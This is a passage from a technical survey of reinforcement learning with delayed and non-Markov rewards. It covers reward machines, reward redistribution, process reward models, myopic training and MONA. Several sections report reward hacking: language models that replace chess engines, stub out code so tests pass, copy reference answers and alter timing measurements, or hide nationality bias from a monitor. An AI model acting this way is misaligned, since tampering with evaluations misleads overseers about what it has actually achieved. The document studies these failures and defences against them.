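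If the reward code uses the detector's labels and the chance of an error depends only on the current step, the reward stays Markov in the product, even with the errors. The agent can maximise this reward correctly, but it differs from the one the designers wanted. False reports are more dangerous than missed pickups, which do little harm here. If the detector misses one pickup in ten, the robot can push against the wall at cell 1 until the machine registers the parcel, which adds about one step every nine trips.

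A memory can also track an event that is close to the right one but not the same. Suppose the corridor robot remembers whether it has visited cell 2, rather than cell 1, since it last left cell 5. A robot moving at random from cell 2 reaches cell 1 before cell 5 three times out of four. Q-learning therefore learns that moving right from cell 4 with this flag set earns 0.75 on average. The quickest way to set the flag is to turn round at cell 2, so the robot learns to walk back and forth between cells 2 and 5. It never visits cell 1, so after at most one delivery it earns nothing. The robot is as unproductive as it was without the flag, and the table is twice as large.

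Learned automata can also encode irrelevant facts. In one of Gaon and Brafman's tests, Q-learning with a learned automaton beat Q-learning with the correct one. The learned automaton had partly encoded where the objects lay on that map, which helps only while the map stays the same. Comparing returns on new maps or reading the automaton's transitions would reveal the problem.

The remaining difficulty is the number of states. Gaon and Brafman learn a separate automaton for each type of reward, and combining the automata multiplies their sizes, so ten independent two-state automata multiply the number of states by 1,024. In their experiments, they counted any automaton with more than 20 states as a failure, then shortened the unrewarded histories and ran the learner again. This keeps the automata small, but it loses rewards that depend on a long history.

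### Which reward hacks memory removes

Adding memory to the state restores the guarantees for the reward as written. Whether this also stops reward hacking depends on why the reward was wrong. The corridor robot has two possible rewards and two possible states, which gives four cases.

| Reward | State is the cell | State is the cell and the parcel bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each arrival at cell 5 | Steps between cells 4 and 5, the best policy for this reward | Steps between cells 4 and 5, still the best policy for this reward |
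| 1 for each delivery | Steps between cells 4 and 5, because Q-learning fails to find a better policy | Walks the whole corridor |

Only the last case gives the designers what they want, because the parcel bit has to go into both the agent's state and the reward. Adding the bit to the state while keeping the arrival reward changes nothing. The original fault was the missing memory, since the designers could not write a Markov reward that favoured the full walk when the state held only the cell number.

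Memory could also repair the boat race, in which an agent collected points by moving back and forth over one arrow. A machine with four states can give 3 points only for the next arrow in order. A lap still earns 4 points, but moving back and forth now loses 1 point per step. A better Markov reward would also have repaired this task.

Memory can make behavior worse when the reward is wrong for another reason. Bacchus and colleagues give two formulas for rewarding a response to a request. The simpler one, "coffee delivered, and once requested", is true of every delivery after the first request. Suppose a delivery that satisfies it gets a reward of 1, every delivery carries a penalty of 0.6, and half the deliveries during exploration come before any request. A robot without memory averages −0.1 per delivery, so it learns to make no coffee. A robot that remembers the request gets 0.4 for each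 later delivery, so after one request it learns to keep bringing coffee that nobody ordered. The better formula, "coffee delivered, and previously not delivered since requested", rewards only the first delivery after each request.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that designers may forget to penalise harmful side effects, and that an agent may find unintended ways to earn reward. They write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem", although the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time. In their office task, the reward machine penalises the agent for breaking decorations only because someone included decorations in the list of events.

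The detector also gives the agent something new to exploit. Suppose the corridor's reward code uses a camera to register pickups, and the camera mistakes cell 4 for cell 1 with probability $f$ each time an empty robot enters cell 4. After a false report, the machine is in "carrying", and the next arrival at cell 5 earns 1 without a parcel. A robot that sees the machine state can turn round as soon as this happens. If it otherwise walks the whole corridor, it earns

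$$\frac{1}{8-6f}$$

per step on average. If it simply steps between cells 4 and 5 and waits for false reports, it earns $f/2$ per step, which is more whenever $f$ is between one third and 1. At $f = 0.1$, the robot still makes real trips, but one in ten of its paid arrivals is false. At $f = 0.5$, it earns 0.25 per step, twice as much as real deliveries alone could earn, and stops delivering. The reward is Markov throughout, so this is not a failure to learn.

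This argument comes from a small model, not an experiment. In the experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the simulator supplied the events without error, so the agents had no faulty detector to exploit. Their results are good evidence that machines help agents learn, but they don't show how agents behave when the labels are unreliable.

The same reasoning applies to a coding agent whose summary omits that it deleted a test. A training system could keep a separate record of deleted and edited tests and add it to every context, which would let the agent distinguish histories that the grader scores differently. If the record came from the agent's own account, the agent could earn reward by leaving out the deletion. A record taken directly from the file system is harder to falsify. For the corridor robot, the corresponding check is to compare the machine's count of deliveries with the number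 of parcels customers received.

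## Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

With memory, an agent can track what has happened, but the reward still arrives late. The simulated runner therefore learned nothing about laps from ordinary updates, even though it could observe the reward machine's state. One remedy is to replace the late reward with smaller rewards on the steps that led to it.

The gain can be large because each Q-learning update carries value back by only one step. Suppose five actions in a row lead to a reward of 1, the table starts at zero, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. After five passes through the sequence, the entry for the first action is $0.1^5 \times 0.9^4$, or about 0.000007. A reward of 1 on the first action would have raised that entry to 0.1 on the first pass. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates grows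 exponentially with the delay.

Rewards for intermediate steps can also change which policy is best, as they did for the bicycle that rode in circles. The designer therefore needs to know which of these rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the usual reward plus

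$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over $T$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a task without end, the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way the extras total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change, so all policies keep their ranking. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the agent gains by ending its episode in a state with a high potential.

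Nothing in this argument requires the original reward to be Markov, and the potential itself may depend on the history.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other extra reward based on state transitions can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about the transitions.

The ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy. In the corridor example with a parcel bit, this potential gives a loaded robot in cell 4 a shaped reward of 0 for moving right and about $-\tfrac13$ for moving left, so the robot can choose correctly from the immediate reward alone. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

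Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. If the potential is only a rough guess, shaping therefore just changes where learning starts, which saves time if the guess is good and wastes it if the guess is bad. Shaping also leaves the original reward at the end, so learning can remain exponentially slow, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out.

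### RUDDER

RUDDER moves the late reward itself. It relies on a condition called return-equivalence. Two processes that differ only in their rewards are return-equivalent if every policy $\pi$ has the same expected return from the start in both:

$$\tilde{v}_0^{\pi} = v_0^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

Spreading a late reward over earlier steps leaves the best policies unchanged if returns are undiscounted and the new rewards in each episode add up to the original total. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, moving a reward ten steps earlier would multiply its value by about 2.9, which could easily change the ranking of policies.

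Many redistributions preserve the total, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues call one optimal if it leaves no expected reward for the future. Each step must then earn the change in the expected total,

$$\bar{R}_t = \tilde{q}_t - \tilde{q}_{t-1},$$

where $\bar{R}_t$ is the expected reward for step $t$, given that step and the one before, and $\tilde{q}_t$ is the Q-value of the state and action at step $t$ under the late reward. To compare actions in a state, the agent only has to average their immediate rewards. The price is that the new reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one, so it is generally not Markov. It also fits only one policy and needs updating as the agent improves.

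The method estimates these changes from data:

1. The agent collects complete episodes. Those whose returns the model predicted badly go into a buffer for extra training.
2. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads each episode and predicts the total return after every step. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) writes the training loss as the squared error at the last step plus a weighted average of the squared errors at all steps.
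3. Each step receives the change in the prediction as its reward.
4. If the final prediction differs from the actual return, the difference becomes one more reward at the end.
5. The agent trains on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats.

In step 2, the network takes as input the changes between consecutive steps instead of the full states. The last state of an MDP has to contain everything that affects a final reward, so a network given that state could predict the return from it alone. The earlier steps that led to the reward would then get no credit.

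In the task with fixed-point bias, for example, the agent earned 1 for action $a_1$ at $A$, or $-1$ at $B$, but received the amount one step later, in $D$. If the network predicts 0.8 after $a_1$ and 0.9 after $D$, the new rewards are 0.8, 0.1 and a final correction of 0.1, which add up to 1. After $B$, a good network immediately predicts about $-1$, so the negative reward is no longer assigned to $D$.

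The guarantee depends on the correction in the fourth step. Without it, the rewards add up to the network's final prediction, so the agent maximises that prediction instead of the return.

RUDDER cannot make up for missing memory. In the exclusive-or task, the reward already arrives with the choice that earns it, and an agent that has forgotten its starting state still averages a reward of 0.5.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to be hard for older methods. In one, the right first two moves give a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at step 20, while any other opening gives 50. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every alternative on all three tasks. They also added it to PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and tested the combination on 52 Atari games. It learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and finished with a higher score on 29, just over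 half. The improvement was clearest on games with long delays, such as Bowling. They warn that the LSTM takes extra time, handles very long sequences poorly and can produce spurious rewards.

### Equal credit for every step

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, proposed a much simpler method, IRCR. It rewards a state and action with the average return of all past episodes that contained them:

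$$r_g(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{i:\,(s,a)\in\tau_i} \frac{R_i - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $\tau_i$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of episodes that contain $(s,a)$, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns so far. The method needs no extra network. With Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), it attaches each episode's scaled return to every step in that episode, and the critic does the averaging.

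Gangwani and colleagues offer only an analogy with another search method to support convergence, and their method can change which policy is best. Suppose a one-step route returns 1, a three-step route returns 0.5, and the lowest return so far is 0. The method gives every step of the three-step route a reward of 0.5, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ that route is worth $0.5(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx 1.36$. The agent therefore prefers it to the better one-step route, which is worth 1. The method needs particular care when episodes vary in length.

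### Q-values over the interval so far

Han and colleagues leave the reward where it is and change the Q-value. Their version takes as input the current state and action and all the earlier steps of the current interval, written $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{Q}^{\pi}(\sigma, s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{d_k}\, r_k \;\middle|\; \sigma, s, a\right].$$

Here $r_k$ is the $k$th interval reward still to come, and $d_k$ is the number of steps until it arrives.

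In the $A$ and $B$ task, this gives $D$ a value of 1 after $a_1$ and $-1$ after $B$, whereas an ordinary Q-value would average the two. Han and colleagues prove that the usual kind of update has $\mathcal{Q}^\pi$ as its only fixed point, whichever policies collected the data, if the data cover every possible sequence. This removes both fixed-point bias and off-policy bias.

A network that reads a long sequence is hard to train, however, so they split the value into a history part and a current part:

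$$\mathcal{Q}(\sigma, s, a) = H(\sigma) + C(s,a).$$

Only $C$ depends on the current action, so the policy learns from $C$ alone, and variation in the earlier steps no longer adds noise to its gradient. A penalty of $(H(\tau_i) - r(\tau_i))^2$ keeps the history part, $H$, close to the interval's actual reward. Without this penalty, $H$ can include credit that belongs to the current action.

The split assumes that the difference in value between two actions is $C(s,a) - C(s,a')$ whatever came before, which matches the stronger form of past-invariance. In the exclusive-or task, that difference would have to be positive after one start and negative after the other, so no choice of $H$ and $C$ works.

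Han and colleagues first tested the method on simulated robots that received the sum of their usual rewards every 15 to 20 steps. Across seven random seeds, plain SAC did worse than the methods that used the new Q-value. On harder tasks, splitting $\mathcal{Q}$ gave faster and steadier learning than using a single recurrent network for all of $\mathcal{Q}$. The version that built $H$ from single steps and pairs of neighbouring steps did best, by a small margin.

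A second comparison, again with seven seeds, used five tasks that gave a reward every 20 steps. RUDDER learned slowly on all five. IRCR did well on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but badly on Ant, Walker2d and Reacher. Han and colleagues suspect that its smoothed rewards misled the agent on those three. The split nearly matched a SAC agent trained for a million steps with a reward at every step.

These results are strong evidence against plain SAC but weaker evidence against redistribution. RUDDER ran on PPO, which cannot reuse old data as SAC can, and Han and colleagues suggest that this made it slow. The rewards were also plain sums, which suit the split.

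### Reward models with memory

When an episode's total reward is not a plain sum, an engineer can fit a reward model that has its own memory. Simpler models fit a reward $\hat{r}(s,a)$ whose sum over each episode matches the total. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that saves computation by fitting the total from a random selection of steps. But none of these simpler models can represent a treasure that has value only after the agent has found a key.

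Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state $h$ that changes at every step. The total for an episode $\xi$ is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

An LSTM learns both $R$ and $\delta$ using only complete episodes and their total rewards. During training, the agent receives the learned reward and also sees $h$, which gives it the memory that RUDDER omits.

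Early and colleagues tried this on five tasks. In one, the agent had to collect a key before entering a treasure zone. In another, the treasure's value grew with the time the agent spent in a charging zone. The hardest required a lunar lander to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off and hover. Some agents trained on the learned rewards matched or beat agents that had the true reward and hidden state. The labels came from a program rather than from people. The researchers also limited $h$ to two numbers because they knew two were enough.

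Their comparison included a model that, like RUDDER, predicted only the running total and then took differences between successive totals to get each step's reward. It predicted totals best on two of the five tasks, but its step rewards were often poor. A network that output each step's reward directly did better on average. Accurate totals are therefore not enough to show that credit has gone to the right steps.

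Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, consider evaluators who give more weight to some moments than others. Their Composite Delayed Reward Transformer predicts a total of the form

$$\hat{R}(\tau) = \sum_{t \in \tau} w_t(\tau)\, \hat{r}_t,$$

where the step reward $\hat{r}_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole interval, including what comes later.

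They tested three ways of combining step rewards besides the plain sum: the sum of squares, the square of the sum, and a smooth version of the maximum multiplied by the number of steps. For rewards of 1, 1 and 4, these give 18, 36 and about 12, while the plain sum is 6. On five control tasks with delays of 5 to 500 steps, the transformer beat SAC, IRCR, Han and colleagues' split and three other methods in most settings. The split worked at short delays but got much worse as delays grew. Each result averages only three runs. With plain sums, the transformer did about as well as the best alternatives, so its flexibility barely hurt its performance.

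*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) gives two implementation details that apply to transformers in general. If rewards arrive several times per episode, the engineer can treat each interval between rewards as its own episode. If the order of steps matters, the model needs positional encoding, an input that marks each step's position. Otherwise it processes the steps as an unordered collection.

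### Process reward models

A reward model learns from behaviour the agent has already produced. Training then moves the agent towards behaviour the model scores highly, which may be unlike anything in the model's data. The learned reward is a new proxy, so a method meant to speed up learning can cause reward hacking.

The clearest evidence comes from language models. Checking the final answer gives one number for a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every reasoning step. Step scores can help. In *TRIAGE* (2026), adding a judge's step scores to outcome-based training raised a language-model agent's success rate from 79.6% to 84.8%.

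Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, asked why PRMs so often fail in training. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong, and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the scores from there on. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest score instead. If $w$ is the worst step of an $n$-step answer with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, step $t$ receives

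$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

In practice, a smooth version multiplies each score by a weight, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. The rest of the training code stays the same.

The following scores come from one of their training examples, a wrong answer to a geometry problem. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem.

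| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Lowest-score credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

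Training on the sum of the scores makes the thinking steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, even the fourth, which has a high score, so the model learns to think without solving anything. Training on the lowest score makes no step more likely, which is appropriate for a wrong answer.

Using the lowest score removes any gain from adding more thinking steps, since extra steps can never raise a minimum. But it does not remove the incentive to stop early. An answer with only the three thinking steps has a sum of 2.71 and a lowest score of 0.75, so it beats the full answer under both rules.

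When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of the step scores from a process reward model (PRM), it collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. The version that used the lowest step score instead of the sum reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on checked answers alone, and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. It also failed at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or nothing at all, because the PRM scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

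Combining the lowest-score rule with correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average, 53.3. Nearly all of the gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the variants using the lowest score, correct answers or both have averages within a point of each other. But the combination also did best on the other two models, by 2 to 4 points. The evidence that summing is dangerous is much stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking of the alternatives.

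Answer checkers can also fail. In one run with doubled process rewards, the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Later tests and rival methods

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits the lowest-score rule with preventing models from thinking endlessly without solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues found a case where a similar rule did not prevent this. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, using only PRM scores as the reward. With one PRM, the reward for an answer was the lowest score among its steps. That reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero and the model's entire output became "Alright, let's solve this problem step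 by step."

A second PRM, which used the score of the last step, rewarded elaborate but wrong reasoning. The reward it gave rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. This was a harsher test than Cheng and colleagues' because the small model could solve almost none of the problems, so there was little correct work to reinforce. It was also not an exact replication, since it applied the lowest score to the whole answer rather than step by step. Still, in both studies, a model trained only on PRM scores ended up exploiting them.

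Resistance to one kind of attack did not predict resistance to another. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for token strings that would raise each PRM's score on flawed solutions. The lowest-score PRM withstood that search, yet ordinary training defeated it within 100 steps.

Like RUDDER, several newer methods reward each step for how it changes a prediction, not for its quality. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's optimal redistribution to segments of a model's reasoning. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) rewards a segment for how much it improves the prospects of the solution so far. It reports that combining these rewards with answer checks makes training steadier than using ordinary PRM scores, but that training on process scores alone leads to reward hacking. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), step $t$ earns $\log(1-h(t))$, where $h(t)$ is the estimated chance that the reasoning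 goes wrong at that step. These rewards are never positive, so adding steps cannot increase the total reward. The method scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 16.7 points above Cheng and colleagues' method, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems.

The shaping theorem suggests a safer way to use the same scores. Let the PRM's score for the text so far be the potential $\Phi$, set the potential of the finished answer to 0, and add the reward $R$ for a checked answer. Without discounting, the rewards from step $t$ on add up to

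$$R - \Phi(s_t).$$

Repeating a good step gains nothing, and a model that stops early loses whatever reward it has accumulated. In a policy gradient method, the PRM then acts as a baseline, which reduces noise if it is accurate and adds noise if it isn't, without changing the best policy. The drawback is that every problem needs a checkable answer. *RED* (2024) also interprets token-level rewards as potential-based shaping, but its total reward comes from a learned reward model, which can still be exploited.

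### Choosing a method

If each reward arrives a known number of steps late, shifting it back by that number is simpler and safer than any method in this section. If the designers can estimate progress but don't want to risk changing the best policy, potential-based shaping is the first method to try. It is the only one of these methods whose guarantee covers discounted returns for any choice of potential. RUDDER suits tasks with complete episodes and no discounting, as long as its final correction is kept.

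For rewards that sum up short intervals, the best evidence supports Han and colleagues' split. The transformer has done better at delays of hundreds of steps, or when a few moments determine the total reward. If the best action depends on earlier events, the agent itself needs a memory, which Early and colleagues' model provides. IRCR takes the least work and is a useful baseline.

An engineer using a process reward model (PRM) should avoid simply summing its step scores and should include checked answers for at least some of the problems. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, checked answers for a tenth of the problems were enough, but only with the lowest-score rule.

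Whichever method is in use, the training log should record the original reward beside the redistributed one. Several patterns point to trouble:

- **The learned reward rises while the original falls.** *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that raised its process reward by repeating the same critique, while its outcome reward declined.
- **Answers or episodes suddenly become much shorter or longer.** Both empty answers and endless repetition have earned high scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 when a model repeats early steps for partial credit without reaching the answer.
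- **Step rewards stop adding up to the actual totals on new episodes.** The agent has probably moved away from the data on which the reward model was trained, and the model needs fresh episodes.
- **Rewording an answer lowers its score.** Tiwari and colleagues rephrased answers without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style.
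- **The step rewards are accurate but the return stays low.** This suggests a learning problem, such as missing memory, rather than an exploited proxy.

These checks have to be frequent. Cheng and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, and their fastest collapse took five.

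## Exploits that use the time before evaluation, and training methods that limit them

Frequent checks help only if the reward still measures what it did when the designers wrote it. An agent can use the time before an evaluation to change what the evaluation measures, as a coding agent does when it deletes a failing test. Its actions can also cause harm after the evaluation ends. Methods that improve credit assignment do not fix either problem, because the agent may already be maximising its reward correctly.

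### Harm that arrives after the episode

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that can press a button in each episode. Pressing it adds 1 to the reward in that episode and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next. Training normally credits each action only with the return of its own episode, so pressing is better by 1 regardless of what the agent did in the previous episode. Over 100 episodes, an agent that always presses gains 100 and loses 990, ending with −890, while an agent that never presses ends with 0.

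The reward in each episode depends on whether the agent pressed in the previous one, so it is not Markov unless the state records the last press. Adding that record doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the penalty for pressing still falls in the next episode, whose reward isn't included in the update. The designers have to count rewards across the episode boundary instead. If they join the episodes into one long task with a discount factor of $\gamma$ per episode, a press is worth $1 - 10\gamma$, and the agent stops pressing if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1. They could also subtract the 10 from the reward of the episode in which the agent pressed, but they would then have to wait an extra episode before training on each one.

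A longer horizon can also give an agent a reason to tamper with future evaluations, because the agent values later rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore treats pressing the button as the desired behaviour. An agent that doesn't press it, giving up 1 now for a better score later, might also behave well during training in order to get something else afterwards. A myopic agent, which has $\gamma = 0$, should never give up reward now for reward later.

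### Is $\gamma = 0$ enough?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether setting $\gamma$ to 0 produces short-sighted behaviour. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on this choice and its previous one, which it can't see.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
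| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately, while cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ optimizes only the immediate reward, so it should defect. With this setting, a simple policy gradient learner defected, but Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs.

With $\gamma = 0$, the Q-value of an action is just the average reward the agent has received for it. Let $q$ be the share of each action's samples that followed the same action. Then

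$$Q(\text{defect}) = -\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12 - q, \qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = 0\cdot q - (1-q) = q - 1.$$

Cooperation looks better when $q - 1 > \tfrac12 - q$, that is, when $q > \tfrac34$. If the agent had chosen its previous action by coin toss, $q$ would be 1/2, and defecting would average 0 while cooperating averaged −1/2. But this agent took the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time, so it tended to repeat its previous action. At $q = 0.9$, defecting averages −0.4 and cooperating −0.1.

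The two actions can have different values of $q$, which helps explain why neither behaviour fully takes over. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections usually follow a cooperation and earn 1/2, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once the agent switches to defecting, only the first defection earns 1/2, and the later ones earn −1/2, which lowers the estimate again. This fits the three failed runs, in which the two Q-values stayed close together.

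The system around the learner can also select for reward over a longer horizon than the learner itself optimises. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Krueger and colleagues found that large populations often learned to cooperate even though every learner had $\gamma = 0$. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2, so copying favours cooperation. A developer who chooses among training runs by their long-run scores selects in a similar way.

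*Open Problems with Myopia* gives further reasons for doubt, which apply to agents that can reason about themselves. If successive agents all think alike, an agent facing the button can infer that its predecessor made the same choice, so it expects a reward of 0 if it refrains and $1 - 10 = -9$ if it presses. An agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. If pressing reduces reward by 10 in every episode after the thousandth, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that point has a selfish reason not to press. These are thought experiments, and the evidence from Q-learning is stronger because it doesn't depend on such reasoning.

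### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in an equal number of copies of the environment, and each learner moves to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner enters that copy next.

With swapping, the previous action in the payoff table was taken by another learner. If a share $c$ of these previous actions were cooperative, regardless of the current choice, defecting earns $c - \tfrac12$ on average and cooperating earns $c - 1$, so defecting is better by 1/2 whatever $c$ is. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary short-sighted learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

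Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where showing a user an article increases their interest in its topic and changes how likely users of that type are to return. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. Typically, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. Swapping also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence each other, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not with real readers who share news.

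### Language-model agents that tamper with their tests

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects examples from models released in 2024 and 2025. It argues that these models often reasoned about how they would be evaluated, whereas earlier agents mostly found exploits by accident.

When researchers at Palisade asked models to beat a strong chess engine, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. In another case, OpenAI was training a model to repair code until all its tests passed. After an error involving Pandas, a data-analysis library, the model wrote a fake local version of the library, then replaced 19 other files with stubs (empty stand-ins) until the tests passed.

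METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that it tried to hack the reward in 1 to 2% of task attempts. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. The agent's program copied the answer from the reference solution, and a later version of the program altered the time measurements that determined its score.

These examples show that capable agents attacked their evaluations, but most come from models tested after training, so they don't show which training rewards led to the behaviour. They also call for different remedies. Copying an answer inside one program is a single action, which a good enough reviewer could reject, whereas overwriting a chessboard earns no reward until the agent plays on and wins.

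### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call an exploit multi-step if at least two of its steps are needed for the high return and neither is enough alone. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive to take the early step for the sake of the later one. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the training system records the immediate reward $r^I$ for each step.
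2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, forecasts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. This forecast becomes the approval reward $r^A$. It must not use what actually happened afterwards.
3. The system cuts the record into separate one-step episodes and gives each one the reward $r^I + r^A$.
4. A standard policy gradient method trains on these short episodes, so no later reward reaches an earlier action.

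The agent therefore aims to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right].$$

With $r^I$ alone, this would be ordinary training with $\gamma = 0$, and the agent would have no incentive to take steps whose benefits come only later. The approval reward adds that incentive, but only for steps the overseer can recognize as valuable.

A good forecast can fully compensate for the short horizon. If $r^A$ is the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the formula is the Bellman optimality equation without discounting, and the resulting policy is optimal. If $r^A$ is instead derived from the value function of an expert's policy, the agent makes the best single improvement to the expert's choice in each state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. An agent trained with MONA can therefore outperform the expert it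 learns from, unlike an agent trained by pure imitation.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in the horizon over which they optimised them.

**Writing tests and then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code depended on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Over ten runs, ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. This code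 earned a high reward but scored badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to less reward but better scores on the separate tests.

**Deciding on loans.** The same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and their nationality in all of them. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

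The agent given ordinary training exceeded this limit while its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for applicants of one nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the 0.4 limit, and the same change had almost no effect on its decisions.

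On a four-by-four grid, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them.

Suppose delivering one box takes 5 steps and the camera trick takes 13. The intended route earns $1 - 4 \times 0.01 = 0.96$ and the trick earns $2 - 11 \times 0.01 = 1.89$, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, a push towards the camera earns only its immediate −0.01 plus the overseer's forecast, which in this experiment came from a policy that delivers a single box. If that push leaves the policy 7 steps from the goal, and the intended push leaves it 4 steps away, the totals are 0.93 and 0.96, so MONA favours the intended push.

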